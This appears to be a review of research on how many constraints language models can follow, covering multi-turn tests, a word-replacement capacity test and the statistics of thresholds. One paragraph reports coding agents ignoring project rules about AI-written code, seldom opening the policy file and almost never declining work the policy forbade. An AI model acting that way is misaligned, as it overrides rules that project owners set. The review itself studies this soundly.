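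When k constraints are in force, the user adds another before the next question with probability 1 − k/6. On average, about five are in force by turn 10 and nearly six by turn 20. The average per-constraint rate of three models fell from 0.81 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 1.00 with one constraint to 0.74 with six, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.68 to 0.40. Because the chat gets longer as constraints accumulate, these figures don't show whether the length of the chat or the number of constraints causes the decline.

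In a second, more informative experiment, Epstein and colleagues left the chats unchanged but repeated all the constraints at the end of the prompt. The model had the same constraints to satisfy but no longer had to search for them.

| Model | Constraints spread through the chat | Also repeated at the end | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
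| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 points. Nearly all of Claude's failures disappeared, so it could follow six constraints at once but had often failed to find them or keep track of them. Gemini still broke a quarter of the constraints when given the full list. Repeating the constraints also emphasizes them, so some of the gain may not come from making them easier to find. For comparison, people who wrote answers with a list of the constraints beside them met 94%.

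The models date from 2024, but repeating the instruction still seems to work. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which compliance fell sharply as requirements were added, but often returned to 90–100% when the instruction was repeated at the end of the prompt.

Repeating a rule doesn't help when the model has seen it and still doesn't follow it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on projects with policies about AI-written code. On their own, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule in the prompt raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement from 37% to 77%. But where the policy required the agent to refuse the work, the refusal rate stayed at 0% for three of the four agents even with the rule quoted, and reached only 10% for GPT-5.5.

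Models can also apply a constraint in one place and miss it in another. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and identified lilies as poisonous to cats, but still recommended other flowers poisonous to cats.

### SEQUOR: up to three constraints over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations with fewer constraints. They extracted constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from a collection of real chats and kept 1,446 that suit many topics and that judges agree on. They also removed those that models tend to satisfy without being told, so that default behavior wouldn't be mistaken for instruction following. A simulated user then asks 50 questions in a row, and a turn counts as a success only if the answer satisfies every constraint in force.

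The table shows how far this all-pass rate fell from the first turn to the last. The paper gives the losses as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11 models.

| Constraints | Average loss | Loss for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

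The abstract reports losses of 11% for one constraint and 40% for several, which are Gemini's figures and much smaller than the average.

Compliance can decline sharply even when there is only one constraint and no others are added. McMillan found a similar decline within coding sessions, where the odds that Claude Code followed its one rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. That figure averages uneven results, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline.

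Part of the average loss in *SEQUOR* may come from models no longer seeing the constraint. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, the testers kept only a sliding window of it, so the opening message with the constraint could drop out. This can't explain all of the loss, because the average was still 27% in another version of the test, which adds and replaces constraints at random and where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

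When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one every ten turns, models' average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, but it then fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. As in MMMT-IF, models follow a recently stated constraint much better than an old one.

#### Is it worse to add constraints one at a time?

The losses of 63% and 38% are not a direct answer to this question. Conversations in the middle row of the table have three constraints throughout, but those in the last row start with one and end with three, so their loss includes the effect of the extra constraints.

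A fairer comparison is between conversations at the same turn with the same number of constraints in force. When the user added a constraint every five turns, the third arrived at turn 11, and from then on accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with all three. If a constraint's age were what mattered, we would expect accuracy to be higher, because two of the three constraints were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. Models may instead treat a new constraint as replacing the old one. Success rates for each constraint would help to test this, but the paper reports only whether an answer met them all.

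*CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, found smaller losses over three turns of accumulating constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96%, 92% and 88%, which matches the product rule if each turn added equally difficult constraints, so there is no sign that it stopped following earlier constraints. Qwen3-235B, with reasoning, fell from 92% to 68%, below the 78% that the same calculation gives.

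#### A judge that is too strict

The judge in *SEQUOR*, GPT-oss-120B, made the wrong decision on 6.1% of test answers. Unlike the lenient judges in earlier sections, it was too strict, rejecting 11.5% of the good answers and accepting only 0.7% of the bad ones. Other models wrote these answers, good or bad as instructed, and people checked only some of them, so a few of the rejections may have been correct.

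This can't explain the loss for a single constraint. The judge is given only the answer and the constraint, so it should be no stricter at turn 50 than at turn 1. If anything, its errors make that loss look slightly smaller than it is.

Judging errors matter more when the number of constraints changes. If the judge wrongly rejected each constraint 11.5% of the time, independently, a flawless model would score about 88% with one constraint and 69% with three. That apparent loss of 19 points is nearly half of Gemini's measured loss of 40. The true distortion is probably smaller, because the testers kept combinations of three constraints only if the judges had accepted answers to them on most tasks.

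## Instruction capacity: measuring load with word-replacement rules

When all the constraints apply to the same text, each new one makes the task itself harder. Kutomanov argues that such tests therefore can't measure how many instructions a model can handle. There are many ways to write a kettle note in at most 60 words, but fewer that include the word "limescale", and fewer still that also avoid commas. A model that fails more often at ten constraints than at one may have reached a limit on how many instructions it can keep track of, or there may be fewer good answers.

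In October 2026, Kutomanov proposed a test meant to avoid this problem. The model copies a meaningless text while replacing certain words with others, and each replacement rule counts as one instruction. The test measures instruction capacity, described as the number of rules a model can handle at a required success rate, with a margin of error.

### How much harder does the task get?

CSE's screening had to reject more random constraint sets as they got longer, so the room for a valid answer clearly shrinks. Vasileva found that prompts made of easy, medium or hard constraints all fell to about the same low all-pass rate by five or six constraints, so the decline doesn't depend on longer lists containing harder types. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show how hard the constraints are to combine. The filter that *ComplexIF* uses to remove unsolvable tasks has a similar gap,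 because it keeps both tasks that the strong model solves once in eight attempts and easier tasks that the model solves every time.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tried to measure the narrowing directly. They call two instructions a soft conflict if following both is difficult but possible, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They added ten compatible instructions to each of 538 prompts, then removed some at random to make versions with fewer instructions. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten.

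Elder and colleagues also tested the instructions in pairs and counted how often the model broke at least one of the two. Their conflict score adds up the results for the pairs and divides by the number of instructions. It rose from 0.24 at two instructions to 2.03 at ten. They conclude that soft conflicts explain part of the decline, and that models probably also struggle with longer lists.

The rise in the score is weak evidence for this. Each instruction belongs to one pair when there are two instructions and to nine pairs when there are ten, so the score would rise ninefold even if the pairs were no harder. Dividing the score by the number of pairs each instruction belongs to gives 0.24 at two instructions and 0.23 at ten. A pair also counts as a conflict when the model breaks one of its instructions for an unrelated reason. If the model follows each instruction 88% of the time, independent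 failures alone would affect 23% of the pairs. The narrowing is real, but how much it contributes to the decline is still unknown.

### Nine criteria for measuring load

Kutomanov lists nine criteria that a test should meet for the number of instructions to measure load. The table states them in plain words and shows the paper's ratings for three kinds of test.

| Criterion | Form rules checked by a program (ManyIFEval) | Constraints scored by a judge model (FollowBench) | Required words (IFScale) |
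|---|---|---|---|
| Each instruction either succeeds or fails, with nothing in between | Partly | No | Yes |
| Following one instruction doesn't limit how the model can follow another | No | No | No |
| All instructions are equally hard | No | No | No |
| A program can work out the right result exactly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Success doesn't depend on wording, understanding or general knowledge | No | No | No |
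| The tester knows where in the list and in the answer each success or failure occurs | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The test runs from almost certain success to almost certain failure | Partly | No | Partly |
| A repeat with new tasks gives the same result within the stated error | No | No | Partly |
| The model can't have memorized the answers | No | No | Yes |

Kutomanov considers the second criterion, independence of the requirements, the most important. A low correlation between failures, like the one in CSE, doesn't satisfy this criterion, because twelve constraints can all become harder to meet without failing together more often.

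Memory tests, such as finding one value in a long list, meet almost all of the nine criteria. But they give the model a single instruction and increase the amount of information it has to search, so they don't measure how many instructions it can follow.

The review doesn't cover LIFT-Bench, where the rules are closer to independent because the prompts divide them among sections. Leading models performed almost as well when rules were added to other sections, which suggests that load has only a small effect on them when the rules don't constrain the same text.

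### Two rules and ten trials

The published example has a text of 20 words and two rules: replace "reign" with "steal", and "james" with "hang".

| Line | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reign cab reign luck cab luck reign reign cab reign | steal cab steal luck cab luck steal steal cab steal |
| 2 | james luck james james luck james cab james cab luck | hang luck hang hang luck hang cab hang cab luck |

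Each of the two words occurs five times, which makes ten trials. GPT-4o mini got all ten right.

A tester controls the load with three settings: the number of rules (two here), the number of different words in the text (four) and the number of times each word occurs (five). Multiplying the last two gives the length of the text. The replacement density, the share of words the model has to replace, is the number of rules divided by the number of different words, which is one half here.

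A script draws the words at random from 2,220 one-syllable nouns. Each noun is a single token for the models Kutomanov checked, so a model can't get half of a replacement right. The new words never occur in the original text, and no word appears in two rules, so one rule's output can't trigger another rule.

A program compares the answer with the correct one line by line. If the model left out the first "cab", line 1 would have only nine words. The program would count the words up to the gap, which include one correct replacement, and mark the other four in that line as failures. It would then start afresh on line 2, where the model could still score five out of five. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure:

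- The model writes the wrong word but keeps the structure of the text.
- It drops or adds a word in one line, then recovers.
- It loses its place by skipping, merging or adding lines, or stops before the end.

After a failure of the third kind, every remaining replacement counts as wrong.

### GPT-4o mini under load

Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Each of the 2,958 prompts had 1 to 256 rules and a text of 20 to 10,240 words. Together, the prompts produced 642,430 trials.

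The model lost its place in 995 prompts, about a third of the total. This happened more often with longer texts and higher replacement densities, but the number of rules made no difference when those two were held constant. Each doubling of the text length multiplied the odds of the model losing its place by about 11. By the paper's figures, about 28% of all trials came at or after the point where the model lost its place. The program marked these trials as failures whether or not the model could still apply the rules.

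#### Estimating the cost of each kind of load

The next step is to estimate how the probability of a correct replacement, p, depends on the load. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the effects of different factors can then be added. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has 2.94.

For each factor, Kutomanov first estimates a separate effect for each range of values, with each range about twice as wide as the one before, and then fits a smooth curve through the estimates. The calculation also allows for some prompts being harder than others. The starting level is 18.81, for the beginning of a short text with one rule and few replacements. These are the amounts that each factor takes off:

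| Factor | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.43 for each doubling |
| Place of the rule in the list | Almost nothing for the first eight, about 1 for the 65th to 128th |
| Replacement density | About 1 when one word in 16 has a rule, 9.35 when every word does |
| Length of the text | Almost nothing up to about 270 words, then 1.6 for each doubling |
| Position in the answer | Little at first, then up to 2.67 for each doubling |

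The effect of text length on the success rate depends on the position in the answer. Near the beginning, length determines the success rate. Further on, position matters more, and long and short texts come to have the same success rate at the same position.

#### From costs to a number of rules

To find the capacity, Kutomanov chooses a required success rate and calculates how far the log-odds can fall before success drops below it. For success to average 95% across prompts, the log-odds for a typical prompt must be at least 4.97. This is higher than 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, because the prompts vary in difficulty. That leaves a budget of 18.81 − 4.97, or 13.84.

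Rules then use up the budget. For m rules, the total cost is:

C(m) = (cost of a list of m rules) + (cost of place 2) + (cost of place 3) + … + (cost of place m)

At 37 rules, the size of the list uses about 2.2 of the budget and the places together use about 11, which leaves almost nothing. The smooth curves give a capacity of 38.1 rules, and the separate estimates give 36.6. The margins of error come from propagating the uncertainty in the fitted values through the same equation.

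The guaranteed capacity is the result of the same calculation for a text in which every word has a rule. The fatigue capacity is measured in words instead of rules, and estimates how far into the answer the model gets before its position alone exhausts the budget. The table gives all three capacities, calculated from the smooth curves, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Capacity | At 95% success | At 50% success |
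|---|---|---|
| Instruction capacity | 38.1 ± 6.1 rules | 46.1 ± 6.6 rules |
| Guaranteed capacity | 17.6 ± 4.0 rules | 29.8 ± 5.1 rules |
| Fatigue capacity | 3,277 ± 571 words | 11,890 ± 1,839 words |

The separate estimates give a guaranteed capacity of 18.7 rules for 95% success. The fatigue capacity at 50% is extrapolated, because the longest text had 10,240 words.

### What does a capacity of 38 rules mean?

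The fitted equation penalizes each replacement for the size of the list and the position of its own rule. The capacity calculation also penalizes it for the positions of all the other rules, so GPT-4o mini's capacity of 38 rules doesn't mean that the model makes 95% of replacements correctly when it has 38 rules.

Under the same ideal conditions, the log-odds for the last of 128 rules fall by about 3 because of the list's size and 1 because of the rule's place in it. That leaves about 15, far above the 4.97 needed for 95%. The equation therefore predicts almost perfect replacements at 128 rules, the most that the fit covers, while the reported capacity implies that the model is at 50% by 46 rules.

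The paper first defines capacity as the number of rules at which the probability of a correct replacement falls to the required rate. By that definition, GPT-4o mini's capacity would be above 128, outside the measured range. According to a later section, the reported figure of 37–38 has a different meaning, because each added rule lengthens the list and also has to be carried out. But the abstract presents it as the number of rules at which 95% of replacements are correct. The margin of error doesn't account for the choice of definition.

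The ideal conditions also can't occur with 38 rules. A text would need at least 608 different words to keep the density down to one word in 16, and the success rate starts to fall well before that length.

#### The same eight rules in different texts

The guaranteed capacity of 18 to 19 rules does not necessarily hold for longer texts either. Kutomanov reports that GPT-4o mini, given the same eight rules, made only about half of the replacements correctly in a text with eight different words, but nearly all of them in a longer text with 64 different words.

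The fitted curves show how much the result depends on the text. These are the success rates they predict halfway through the answer, with eight rules throughout:

| Length of text | 64 different words | 8 different words |
|---|---|---|
| 320 words | Over 99% | 88% |
| 1,280 words | 98% | 35% |
| 5,120 words | 67% | 2% |

A capacity without a stated text length and replacement density therefore can't tell a developer whether the model will cope, even on this test.

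Density also accounts for most of the decline when a tester adds rules to a fixed text. If a text has 64 different words and the number of rules rises from 8 to 64, the log-odds for the last rule in the list fall by about 9.3. The higher density accounts for 7.3 of that drop, and the longer list and the rule's later place in it account for about 2.

Part of the original objection still applies, because adding rules changes the kind of work the model has to do, even though the rules don't restrict each other's correct answers. With few rules, the model mostly copies the text. When every word has a rule, none of the words in the correct answer appear in the original, so copying no longer helps the model keep its place. Kutomanov suggests this is one reason dense texts collapse more often.

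How much each of these factors contributes is uncertain. Very low densities require long texts, so the estimates for density and length are strongly correlated, and separating them depends on assuming that their effects are additive.

### Would it work for other models and real prompts?

Only GPT-4o mini has been measured so far. Kutomanov acknowledges that its curves may not apply to other models and proposes measuring many more. The GPT-4o mini run used about 16 million tokens, worth roughly $6. Newer models can write much longer answers and often cost more per token, so the paper estimates that measuring Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $3,800 and GPT-6 Astra about $9,500. Once the shape of a model's curves is known, repeat measurements should cost at most a tenth as much.

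The code and data are public, so anyone can recalculate the results. The program that chose which combinations of settings to test is private, but Kutomanov argues that this doesn't matter because the capacities depend only on the published data. Recalculating the capacities only checks the arithmetic. The eighth criterion requires that a new set of tasks give the same capacity, and checking that would take a second measurement.

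Replacing words in a meaningless text is very unlike most uses of a language model. The paper explains that the text is deliberately meaningless, because meaning would bring back differences in knowledge and understanding. It also argues that the task keeps the basic structure of a real one, with instructions, an input and an answer based on both. But a replacement rule applies to one word at a time, while a word limit or a required tone applies to the whole response, and following it may involve planning that this test doesn't require.

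#### Weighing a prompt

No experiment has yet shown that instruction capacity predicts how well a model follows real prompts. Kutomanov plans to connect the two by measuring each prompt's "weight" in rules. A tester would add a real prompt to the word-replacement task, measure how much the replacements got worse, and work out how many extra rules would have the same effect. A prompt that worsened the replacements as much as 20 extra rules would have a weight of 20. This assumes that a prompt affects replacements in the same way as extra rules do, which Kutomanov says still needs testing.

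Some evidence suggests that one task can interfere with another in this way. In Mittal's experiments, as Kutomanov describes them, adding a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Qi and colleagues also found that models solved fewer problems when they had to follow added constraints. Part of a prompt's effect could come from its length alone, so a tester would need to compare the prompt with neutral text of the same length.

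A single weight may also hide which instructions are at risk, so two prompts with the same weight could fail in different ways. Mittal found that harder tasks reduced compliance with formatting requirements by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements that apply at the end of the answer, and hardly changed for prohibitions.

The unit of weight also depends on how capacity is defined. Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement by 1 when the model already has 37 rules. The prompt would weigh as much as about two additional rules under the capacity calculation, but about 47 under the equation fitted to the trials.

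## What one threshold leaves out

A threshold is the number of constraints at which a model's results cross a chosen cutoff. Two models that appear in several of the tests show how much this number depends on the test:

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required words in a report | List length at which words begin to go missing | Still includes 99% at 5,000 | About 750 |
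| CSE, mixed constraints | Half-life | 7 | 3 |
| LIFT-Bench, rules for sections | Average score | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| LIFT-Bench, rules for the whole response | Average score | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Depending on the measure, GPT-5.5 can follow 5,000 constraints or only six, the last count before its half-life. It beats DeepSeek on three of the four measures and loses on the fourth.

If "this model can follow N constraints" describes a limit of the model, N should stay about the same when a tester changes the cutoff, draws new prompts, extends the test or allows longer answers. It should also hold for the kinds of constraint that users set.

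### Why 5,000 on one test and 7 on another

Arize scored answers by the per-constraint rate, while Vasileva's half-life uses the all-pass rate, but this explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 included every word on lists of 500, so its threshold on Arize's test would be above 500 even by the all-pass rate. It would almost certainly be below 5,000, where the average report was missing about 50 words.

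The scoring rule therefore accounts for at most a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 70 or more comes from the constraints and other differences between the tests. The reverse calculation also suggests that the scoring rule explains only part of the gap. With a cutoff of 99% per constraint, GPT-5.5's threshold on CSE would be zero, because it satisfied 98.4% of CSE's constraints when it had only one to follow.

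Even on a single test, the same responses can produce several thresholds. The next table shows how many CSE constraints each model can be given before its rate first drops below the cutoff.

| Model | All-pass rate, 50% cutoff | Per-constraint rate, 50% cutoff | Per-constraint rate, 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 12 or more | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 5 | 2 |
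| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than the smaller Flash-Lite in the first column and lower in the second. Over the whole test, it ranks third of 15 models by all-pass rate and eleventh by per-constraint rate. Vasileva attributes the difference in rank to missing answer tags in the model's responses, which often cause many constraints to fail at once.

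### The cutoff

A model can have a threshold without having any limit. Suppose it follows each constraint with probability p, however many there are, and its failures are independent. The highest number of constraints at which its all-pass rate is at least c is then:

N = ln(c) / ln(p), rounded down

| Cutoff for the all-pass rate | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 105 |
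| 80% | 11 | 22 | 223 |
| 50% | 34 | 68 | 692 |

If a model follows each constraint independently with probability p = 0.98, the threshold is 5, 11 or 34 constraints, depending on whether the cutoff is a 90%, 80% or 50% chance of following them all. When p is close to 1, the 50% threshold is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so it gives the same information as the error rate, 1 − p. A report that models can now follow ten times as many constraints may therefore mean only that they make a tenth as many mistakes per constraint.

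Reporting thresholds for two cutoffs helps distinguish these cases. When p is constant, the 50% threshold is about 6.6 times the 90% threshold, apart from rounding. If a model instead always followed up to 34 constraints and always failed at 35, both thresholds would be 34.

On CSE, GPT-5.5's thresholds are about two and six constraints, a ratio of roughly three. When given two constraints, it followed each one 96.0% of the time. If that rate had held for longer lists and failures were independent, its 50% threshold would have been 16. The actual threshold is lower because the per-constraint rate fell as the list grew.

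The cutoff can also change which model looks better. With an 80% cutoff for the all-pass rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.7, because Gemini passes 90.5% of single-constraint prompts and Claude passes 78.9%. With a 50% cutoff, Claude leads because it meets the cutoff with up to five constraints, while Gemini meets it with up to three.

### Do abrupt scores mean abrupt changes?

Researchers have had a similar argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored.

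One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples is adding two four-digit numbers, where an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The product rule for constraints also applies to tokens, so if each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is right with probability of about p^L. When they instead scored outputs from GPT-3 models of different sizes by the number of wrong tokens, the apparent jump in performance became a smooth improvement.

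"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. Small test sets contributed to the apparent jumps in ability. Small models that had seemed to score zero on arithmetic scored above chance when tested on more questions.

Applied to constraints, the same formula makes differences between models look abrupt. With fifty constraints, raising the per-constraint success rate from 95% to 99% raises the all-pass rate from 8% to 61%, so a new model may seem to have gained a new ability. But if a model's per-constraint rate stays constant, its all-pass rate falls gradually as constraints are added.

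Later studies found jumps in performance that remain under a different score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The probability they assigned to the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same turning point.

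*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all.

These replies show that an abrupt change in the all-pass score neither establishes nor rules out an abrupt underlying change. They are about how models change with size or training, so they aren't evidence that a finished model breaks down at a particular number of constraints. The per-constraint rate is a better place to look. On IFScale, o3's rate fell by 35 points between 250 and 500 required words. A threshold with a 50% cutoff would miss this drop because o3's rate never fell below 50%.

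#### Averages over easy and hard prompts

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging easy and hard items together can also make a threshold misleading. Suppose a model passes half of its prompts with up to 4 constraints and the other half with up to 40. Its overall all-pass rate drops to 50% at 5 constraints and stays there through 40. A 50% cutoff gives a threshold of 40, but would give 4 if the model did slightly worse, and neither number describes both kinds of prompt.

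### How uncertain is a threshold?

Suppose a tester gives the model with p = 0.98 50 prompts, each with 34 constraints. The true all-pass rate is about 50%, and the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The curve falls by only about one percentage point per added constraint there, so the threshold's standard error is about 7 constraints, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 22 to 50 constraints. Reducing the standard error to one constraint would take about 2,450 prompts.

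Steeper curves give more precise thresholds. CSE has about 340 solvable prompts for each number of constraints, so the standard error of an all-pass rate near 50% is about 2.7 points. GPT-5.5's all-pass rate falls by an average of at least 8 points per constraint up to its half-life, so sampling error moves that half-life by only about a third of a constraint.

Taking the first measured score below 50% as the threshold also tends to put the threshold too low, because each extra measurement is another chance for an unlucky result. If the tester runs 50 new prompts at every number of constraints, the model with p = 0.98 has about a 60% chance of scoring below 50% at least once by 30 constraints, although its true rate stays above 50% until 35. Fitting a curve to all the measurements avoids this bias if the curve has the right shape.

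#### Small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the standard formula for the margin of error usually gives a margin that is far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods.

Many experiments on constraints are small. IFScale has five reports per list length, and Eliav's test has 20 essays for each combination of model, rule count, format and placement. If all 20 essays fail, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that passes 14% of the time would fail all 20 in about 5% of such tests.

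#### Related prompts and related checks

The formula also assumes that results are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For DROP, a reading test of this kind, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. Its questions therefore gave about the same precision as a ninth as many independent questions.

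Failures to follow constraints on the same response can be correlated. The average correlation between failures in CSE was only 0.067, but if 160 rules on one essay were correlated to that degree, the standard error of the per-constraint rate would be 3.4 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

Retrying the same prompts reduces variance less than adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, where answers either pass or fail and the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, retries remove at most two thirds of the variance, however many are run. They would remove less on CSE, where retries usually repeat the same outcome. Goldstein and colleagues handle this correctly by averaging eight answers to each prompt and calculating the margin of error across prompts.

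Correlated results can also make a comparison more precise. When two models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt, because some prompts are hard for both. If each model's score has a standard error of 7.1 points, the standard error of the difference is 10 points when their results are uncorrelated, but 7.1 points when the correlation is 0.5. The same method suits a test like ManyIFEval, which gives a model the same tasks with five constraints and with ten.

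### When the test ends too early

If performance never falls to the cutoff, the test gives only a minimum for the model's capacity. This happened with GPT-4 on FollowBench and with the newer models on IFScale's original 500 words. Kutomanov wants tests to continue until failure is almost certain, because otherwise the capacity is an extrapolation.

GPT-5.5's results on CSE show how far off an extrapolation can be. In Vasileva's fit to its results for one to eight constraints, the per-constraint rate falls by 2.7% of its value with each added constraint. Continuing that decline from 98.4% at one constraint gives about 73% at twelve, but the measured rate at twelve was 53.0%. The extrapolated rate would not fall below 50% until 26 constraints.

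A threshold is also imprecise when the counts tested are far apart. Eliav tested 20 rules and then 40, and Claude Sonnet 5's all-pass rate fell from 75.0% to 23.8% between them. The rate could have crossed 50% anywhere in that range. A straight line between the two points crosses 50% at about 30 rules, and an exponential curve crosses it at about 27.

### When performance goes back up

A single threshold also assumes that a model that fails with N constraints will fail with more than N. Claude Opus 4.7's per-constraint rates on CSE don't follow this pattern:

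| Constraints | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 78.9% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 78.0% |

With an 80% cutoff, Claude fails at one constraint, passes at two to five and fails again at six. Its threshold is zero if the tester stops at the first failure and five if the tester uses the highest number of constraints that passes. The low score at one constraint might be due to a different mix of constraint types in those prompts.

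GPT-5.5's figure of 5,000 words has a similar problem, because it ignores the dip at 4,000.

### Is it the model or the settings?

The larger output budget that raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-life on CSE also made its curve much flatter. In the fitted curves, each added constraint reduced its per-constraint rate by 27% with the smaller budget and by 12% with the larger one.

Vasileva says that Claude Opus 4.7 rose in the ranking with a larger budget "without any change to its compositional capacity". If so, the half-life measures something besides that capacity. o3's results on IFScale showed that reasoning effort has a similar effect.

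Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, may matter too. Vasileva set it to zero, so that models always choose the most likely next token, although GPT-5.5 doesn't accept the setting. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results more consistent, because it can change the scores. For example, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time will always answer it correctly at temperature zero, and one that would answer it correctly 40% of the time never will. If something similar happens with constraints, a gradual decline could become sudden.

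Wording can also affect scores. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who gave models several close variants of each IFEval task and counted a task as solved only if the model solved every variant. Scores fell by as much as 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most consistent model. Some of this drop comes from the all-pass scoring. A model with a 95% chance on each of four variants would solve all four only 81% of the time, even if the wording made no difference.

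### What thresholds are good for

Despite these problems, thresholds are useful. A developer deciding whether to split a long prompt needs a maximum number of rules, and a curve alone doesn't give one. The all-pass rate is also the right measure when another program has to read the output.

Thresholds also make differences between strong models easier to see. If a model's success rate per constraint stays constant as constraints are added, halving its error rate roughly doubles its 50% threshold, even when the success rate is already close to 100%.

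Within one test, half-lives rank models reasonably well. Ranking CSE's 15 models by half-life never reverses their order by overall all-pass rate. But the measure is coarse, since seven models share a half-life of 2 while their all-pass rates range from 11.3% to 18.8%.

For practical use, the cutoff should depend on how serious a failure would be. A service that sends 1,000 unchecked replies a day would send 100 faulty ones at a 90% all-pass rate. A lower rate may be acceptable if a program can catch failures and request another answer, but only if retries succeed often enough, and on CSE they often failed.

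### What to report beside the number

A threshold is much more informative when reported with the full curve, which shows both the all-pass and the per-constraint rate at every number of constraints tested. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and the number of groups when questions are related. For constraint tests, this means stating how many separate tasks the prompts come from. If performance never falls to the cutoff in, for example, a test of up to 12 constraints, the result should be "more than 12" instead of an extrapolated number.

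The table sets out the other details for GPT-5.5's two results.

| Detail | Half-life of 7 on CSE | 99% at 5,000 required words |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | All-pass rate, 50% cutoff | Per-constraint rate, no fixed cutoff |
| Constraints | 36 types, all applying to the same text | One type, with no length limit |
| Other rate at that point | 83.8% of constraints satisfied | All-pass rate not given |
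| Range tested | Every number from 1 to 12 | Lists drawn from 10,000 words |
| Sample | About 340 prompts per number of constraints | 92 calls in total, including trial runs |
| Refusals | Counted as failures | Half-finished reports counted as failures |
| Output limit | 4,096 tokens | Not given |
| Other runs | 7 in one experiment, 8 in another | No independent rerun |

The wording should also stay close to what the tester measured. Developers could take "GPT-5.5 can follow six constraints" to apply to any prompt. A more precise claim is "GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in at least half of CSE's prompts with up to six constraints," which identifies the test and makes clear that the model may have failed on up to half of the prompts.
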